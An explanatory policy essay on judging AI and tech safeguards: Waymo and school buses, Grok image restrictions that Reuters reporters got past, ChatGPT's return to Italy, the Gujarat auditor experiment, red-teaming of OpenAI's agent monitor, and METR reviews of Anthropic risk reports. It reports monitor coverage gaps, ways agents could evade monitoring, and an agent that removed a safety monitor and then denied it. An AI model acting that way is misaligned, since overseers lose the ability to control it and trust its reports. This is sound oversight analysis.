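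The incident on 12 January shows how a fix can work as designed and still leave the danger in place. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, used video to reconstruct what happened. The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to one of the company's remote workers, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs.

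Better bus-recognition software would not have helped much if the car then deferred to a person who made a mistake. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers. But parents had been told about a remedy for cars passing buses, and this car still passed one after stopping correctly.

Austin's schools had counted 20 violations by Waymo's cars by early December. They had counted 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Four more in about six weeks, including the winter holidays, are too few to show whether the cars were breaking the law less often.

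### What "most incidents came after the fix" can mean

In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update. The agency replaced its preliminary investigation with a recall query, which will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA's public filing includes the phrase "a large number of reported incidents", but the total is hidden (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

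Outsiders can't tell whether the fix failed because they have neither a total nor the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met. The period after the update was much longer than the part of the school year before it, and Waymo may also have been driving more miles each week. Its cars could therefore have met many more stopped buses after the update than before it, for example 108,000 compared with 12,000 (these numbers are invented).

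| | Stopped buses met | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the update** | 12,000 | 20 | 1 in 600 |
| **After the update** | 108,000 | 30 | 1 in 3,600 |

In this example, 60% of the violations came after the update, even though it cut the violation rate by five sixths. The real figures could equally well show no improvement. NHTSA's statement does establish that the update didn't end the problem. The number of children at risk depends on the total number of violations as well as the rate, and if a company halves its error rate but triples its fleet, the total still rises.

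Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Some violations could have gone uncited, since someone has to record the incident and decide to issue a penalty, and schools were closed for part of that time. But the period also includes much of the spring term and the start of the autumn term. If the claim is right, Waymo probably solved most of the problem, though some months after it told the regulator it had finished.

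### Grok's image restrictions

At the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real women into sexualised images. Some showed children. Grok posted many of the images publicly on Musk's social network, X.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January. X first limited image generation to paying customers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis, and that it would block such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its ban on 23 January. Indonesia lifted its ban on 1 February, after X sent the government a letter describing its new measures, but officials warned that they could block Grok again.

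Britain and the European Union had a different kind of leverage, because they can fine a platform a share of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation two days before X announced the restrictions and kept it open afterwards. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, almost two weeks after the announcement.

Nine Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain tested Grok's restrictions in two rounds. They uploaded photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, after Malaysia had lifted its ban. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests.

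The rate fell from 82% to 67%. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if nothing about Grok had changed between the rounds. A rate of 67% is still strong evidence that the safeguard was unreliable, since a working filter would have stopped nearly all of these requests.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer such images than before. The reporters had generated theirs by using the chatbot privately. The restrictions therefore reduced one real harm, because a humiliating picture does more damage when strangers can see it under the victim's own post. They did much less to stop someone from making a picture in private and sending it to the victim's classmates. An official who checked only X would have seen a great improvement but not the images people could still make privately.

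These results don't show what users in Malaysia or Indonesia could do after the bans ended, because the reporters were in other countries and X had promised blocks that varied by country. Either government could have run the same test locally in an afternoon.

### ChatGPT's return to Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made the first serious attempt to use a ban to force changes to a chatbot. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there. A bug had recently shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data, and that ChatGPT had no way to keep out children under 13, although its terms excluded them.

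The authority published its conditions in April, and ChatGPT came back in Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice and a form for people to object to its training on their data. New users there had to give their age, and returning users had to click a button to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

The Garante could check within minutes that the notice, the form and the button existed, but it was much harder to check whether they worked. A child of 11 could press the button, and a person who filled in the form could not see whether OpenAI had left their data out. The Garante seems to have understood the problem with the button, because it also asked OpenAI to plan a proper age verification system and have it working by the end of September, but it let ChatGPT return before that system existed.

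In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, had not reported the bug to the authority, and had not set up age verification. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the penalty in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

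The fine and its annulment are poor evidence of whether the April 2023 fixes worked. The fine was largely for what OpenAI had done before the fixes, and the dispute was over whether the company had broken the law, so nobody had to count how many children were using ChatGPT before and after the button appeared.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools that hide a person's location rose. Many of the people the ban was meant to protect had apparently found a way around it, so the government gave up less protection than it might seem when it let ChatGPT return. The ban was still costly to OpenAI, which gave the Garante its leverage.

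### Where the later evidence came from

| Case | Could outsiders see the fix? | Where did later evidence come from? | Could the regulator act again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driver warnings | Partly | Crash reports, many from Tesla, and agency tests | Yes, and it opened an inquiry the day it closed the first |
| Tesla's unexpected braking | No | Owners' complaints | Yes, because it kept the case open for four years |
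| Waymo and school buses | No | Cameras on the buses | Yes, and it opened an inquiry a year after the update |
| Grok's images | Yes, by asking for one | Journalists' tests | Yes, by blocking it again or through open investigations |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes | Very little about harm | Yes, but a court annulled the fine |

Officials can easily see some fixes that they can't easily evaluate. The age button in Italy was the most visible of these safeguards, but it produced almost no information about children. Waymo changed software that nobody outside the company could read, but Austin's school buses carried cameras. The schools had every reason to report what the cameras recorded, so Waymo could not have kept the January incident quiet.

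The source of the data probably matters more than its quantity. NHTSA had detailed information from Tesla on hundreds of crashes, but it had to ask the company for the mileage figures needed to interpret the later ones. Owners' complaints about braking were cruder evidence, but the agency received them directly and in the same form every year, so a fall from 300 to 3 was meaningful.

NHTSA also has a routine way to re-examine a remedy it has accepted, called a recall query. Officials can open one without admitting they were wrong to accept the remedy, and the company knows from the start that one may follow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can likewise restore the controls on Claude Fable 5. But he has nothing like the school bus camera footage to help him judge when to do so, because a hospital whose computers have been attacked usually can't tell which AI model the attacker used, if any.

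Of the five fixes, only the one for unexpected braking has numbers that clearly point to success. These cases don't give a reliable failure rate for negotiated safeguards, because they are biased in both directions. Fixes that work are less likely to get a second look, since journalists test safeguards they suspect are weak and NHTSA opens a recall query when incidents continue. But crashes and public images are hard to hide, and a company that expects to be found out has more reason to make its fix work. Safeguards against harms that leave no trace may do worse than these did, and researchers are least likely to have tested them.

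## How can a regulator tell a working safeguard from a display of one?

Austin's schools caught Waymo's mistakes because they had cameras on their own buses. A regulator without its own evidence usually has to rely on an inspector the company chose and paid. A large experiment in India tested whether changing who chooses and pays the inspector leads to more honest reports and less harm.

### The auditors of Gujarat

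In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began to require yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured what came out of its chimneys and pipes. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200, and the average price of about $480 was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

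Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the factories at random, and for two years changed four things about their audits:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse.
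2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover an honest audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' got about $1,050 an audit, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

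The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of those factories too. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did.

| | Factory chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
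| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. If pollution followed a bell curve, that drop would move an average factory to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

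Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at factories where they did not depend on the owner for their fee, so the improvement did not come just from finding more honest people. Random checks also make routine cheating hard to hide. If an auditor invents the readings for 15 factories and each factory has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that engineers visit none of them is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

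The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since an auditor who fears a repeat visit may still alter the figures if the factory decides whether to hire him again. The new system did not end false reporting, as the cluster of readings just under the limit shows. Each audit cost about $420 more than the usual price, plus the cost of the repeat visits.

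Gujarat's regulator was also willing to act on bad news. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. It had also joined the research team and approved the changes, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. An agency that did not want to know the truth would probably have refused.

The White House accord of September 2026 has each AI company hire its own external auditor, which is how Gujarat's audits worked before the experiment. A government could copy the experiment's central fund and surprise checks fairly easily. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder because there are only a handful of leading companies and few qualified evaluators.

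The larger obstacle is that AI evaluators may lack a standard measure like the one the engineers had for dust in a chimney. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so talk of "auditing" safety claims is premature. If two evaluators use the same poor test, the second will confirm the first one's mistake. Repeat checks are more useful for simpler claims, such as how many requests a filter blocks or how much activity a monitor covers.

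### Three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor its internal AI agents, which write code and do other work for its staff. The monitor looks for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, and passes suspicious cases to people. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let two outsiders test this safeguard. One came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the other from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety.

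The testers had unusually good access. They could read OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They also worked under supervision, with an escort on site and on OpenAI devices that never left the building (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

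In March, OpenAI said that its monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic. The testers estimated that from May to July the monitor missed about 10% of the coding-agent traffic it was supposed to cover, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two figures cover different months and may define coverage differently, so OpenAI's could have been correct when published. But readers would not have expected a gap a hundred times as large a few months later. The testers' figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI had not logged the data they needed.

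Coverage also depended on which agents the testers counted. They estimated that OpenAI meant to monitor 99.2% of its coding agents' traffic, but only 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from its stronger models on one of its main systems. They could not work out how much agent activity there was on a separate research system. When they arrived, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

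The testers also found several ways an agent could in principle avoid the monitor or stop it from working. They could not check whether any agent had done so, but Constantin notes an earlier report that an OpenAI agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Other results were reassuring. The monitor seemed to fail on fewer than 0.2% of the requests it received, and with minor exceptions it saw everything the agents saw.

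OpenAI's staff found the 10% gap before the visit and fixed it while the testers were there. The company later told METR that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards and extended the monitor's intended coverage. METR has not checked either claim. The exercise therefore provides good evidence that the monitor had gaps in July, but little evidence that it works now.

### What Anthropic's public report left out

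In August 2026, in one of its regular risk reports, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and had much less access than the testers at OpenAI.

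Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not attribute the low risk to the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A regulator should care why a risk is low, because if the reason is the model's limited abilities, the risk can rise with the next release even if every safeguard stays in place.

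In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's earlier report, about AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An official who checks only whether a company's conclusion is right could therefore approve a method that will fail later.

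METR reviewed the same topic again in November, this time with a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Outside testing does not always embarrass the company. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed, but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on sabotage by its models.

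### When the company controls the door

All these reviews took place on terms that the companies had agreed to, and the terms varied a good deal.

| Review | What the reviewers could use | What the company could keep out of the published account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, October | Code, documents and interviews | Anything it considered confidential or sensitive, and METR had no automatic right to describe the cuts |
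| Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review, though it cut nothing |
| Anthropic on automated research, November | The private risk report and other internal data | Non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were cuts |

Readers of the OpenAI review have the least evidence to judge by. The testers wrote a 61-page report for the company, which had the final say over what was too sensitive for the short public account. Some secrecy is reasonable, because instructions for evading a monitor would help attackers and possibly the agents themselves. But an official who relied on the public account could not tell whether OpenAI had removed details because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

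In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

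METR's reviews criticise both companies in some detail, so they don't look like the work of a captured auditor. But an evaluator who needs another invitation has some of the same incentives as an auditor in Gujarat who needed another contract. A company can also refuse to invite anyone. The two that invited METR may have better monitoring than those that did not, so their results are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

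On 15 October, Anthropic loosened its terms by giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team has, and by giving up any veto over what they publish about risk (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This fixes the worst feature of the October review. But Anthropic can still end the access, whereas under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism the outside group would have a right to see the evidence. A law could give evaluators that right and require that they be paid from a common fund.

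### The argument over a prediction score

Reviews like METR's take weeks and end in judgements that other experts may dispute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a simpler approach in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies would track how well a model predicts text before its later training, and use the score to help set shared safety standards. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Sam Altman linked the idea to the companies' promise in the White House accord to develop such standards. Officials may therefore have to decide whether a limit based on this score would be a working safeguard.

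A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). Its score is the average loss over a long text, and a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to this score. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. Models that scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

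Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on this score "and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

The score is useful as a warning because prediction can keep improving after models answer everything correctly on ordinary tests, which then stop being informative. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A regulator would want to know that, even though OpenAI's test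 uses little text and the change could partly be an artefact of the measurement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called the score an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. One drawback is that it misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The examples below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) took from his post, compare OpenAI models' prediction scores with their results on Anthropic's own index of capability.

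| Model | Prediction score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, even though o3 was more capable on this index. Anthropic chose the index, but few people who have used both would dispute that o3 was better at hard reasoning problems.

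A company could also game the score. Kaplan notes that the way a company trains the model or formats the test can change the result. Under a limit on capability, a company would want its model to look less capable than it is. This is much easier to arrange than the high score most tests reward, which takes some skill to get.

Comparing companies is difficult even if they are all honest, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 9. If one model splits the sentence into 10 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the other splits it into 12, its average is 0.75, so it appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but only if the companies used the same text. At present each tests its models on its own private code, and OpenAI's essays name no outside body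 to check the results, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Kaplan's most serious objection is that companies will respond to a limit on only the first stage of training by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open models with the same prediction score, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had a strong reason to find other ways to improve.

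Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer one measure to another, but Kaplan's figures illustrate the point well whatever his motives. He would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and have outside evaluators work inside the companies. Those measures assess the danger more directly, although they are harder to carry out and a company could try to game them too.

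The prediction score seems better suited to triggering an inspection than to replacing one, because even a perfect score would measure only when a company had to stop. Pachocki's limit would lift once developers had, for example, a better way to monitor a model than reading its written reasoning, but someone would still have to judge whether the new method worked.

### Six questions to ask about an offered safeguard

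An official with two weeks to respond to a company's offer cannot run an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but can ask for the kinds of evidence that made that experiment convincing and treat a refusal as a reason for caution.

1. **What harm should the safeguard reduce?** Responsible Care seems to have reduced chemical accidents but not pollution, so a general promise of "safety" would have hidden half the story. In Gujarat, the researchers measured what left the chimney, not whether the factory had filed its audit. The question costs little except expert time. A precise answer may help attackers, so the company may need to give it in private.

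2. **What would happen without it?** The Gujarat result depends on comparison factories, and NHTSA struggled to judge Tesla's remedy without knowing how far the cars had driven. For a new filter, the company can run the old one silently on the same requests and record what each would have blocked. This exposes nobody to extra danger, but it uses computing power, and somebody has to read a sample of users' requests.

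3. **Does it stop attacks that the company has not seen?** Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Fable 5 classifier covered the technique it had trained the classifier to block. Independent testers should write new variants and keep them secret. If 50 varied attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 6%, and it takes roughly 300 failures to be fairly confident that it is below 1%. Good variants need scarce experts, who have to write new ones once the company has seen the old.

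4. **How many harmless users does it block?** Blocked answers badly hurt Fable 5's ranking on a science test, and China's standard limits wrongful refusals. Reviewers can read a random sample of blocked requests. At two minutes each, 1,000 requests would take about 33 hours. The company has an interest in calling many of them harmless if it wants a looser filter, so its own staff should not do all the reading.

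5. **What data will arrive later?** In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test on the day of the deal could not have detected a gap that opened afterwards. The agreement should say which records the company will keep and when it will hand them over, because testers at OpenAI found that some of the data they needed did not exist. Storage is cheap, but the records may contain private information, and officials have to read them. Gujarat's regulator had given most audit reports only a cursory look, because it did not believe them.

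6. **Who can reopen the deal, and on what evidence?** NHTSA could examine Tesla's and Waymo's remedies again after accepting them, and Gujarat's factories knew that the regulator could cut off their electricity. The cost is uncertainty for the company, along with the risk that officials will use the power to settle some other quarrel, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Both sides can reduce that risk by agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the share of new attacks that get past the filter in a repeat test six months later.
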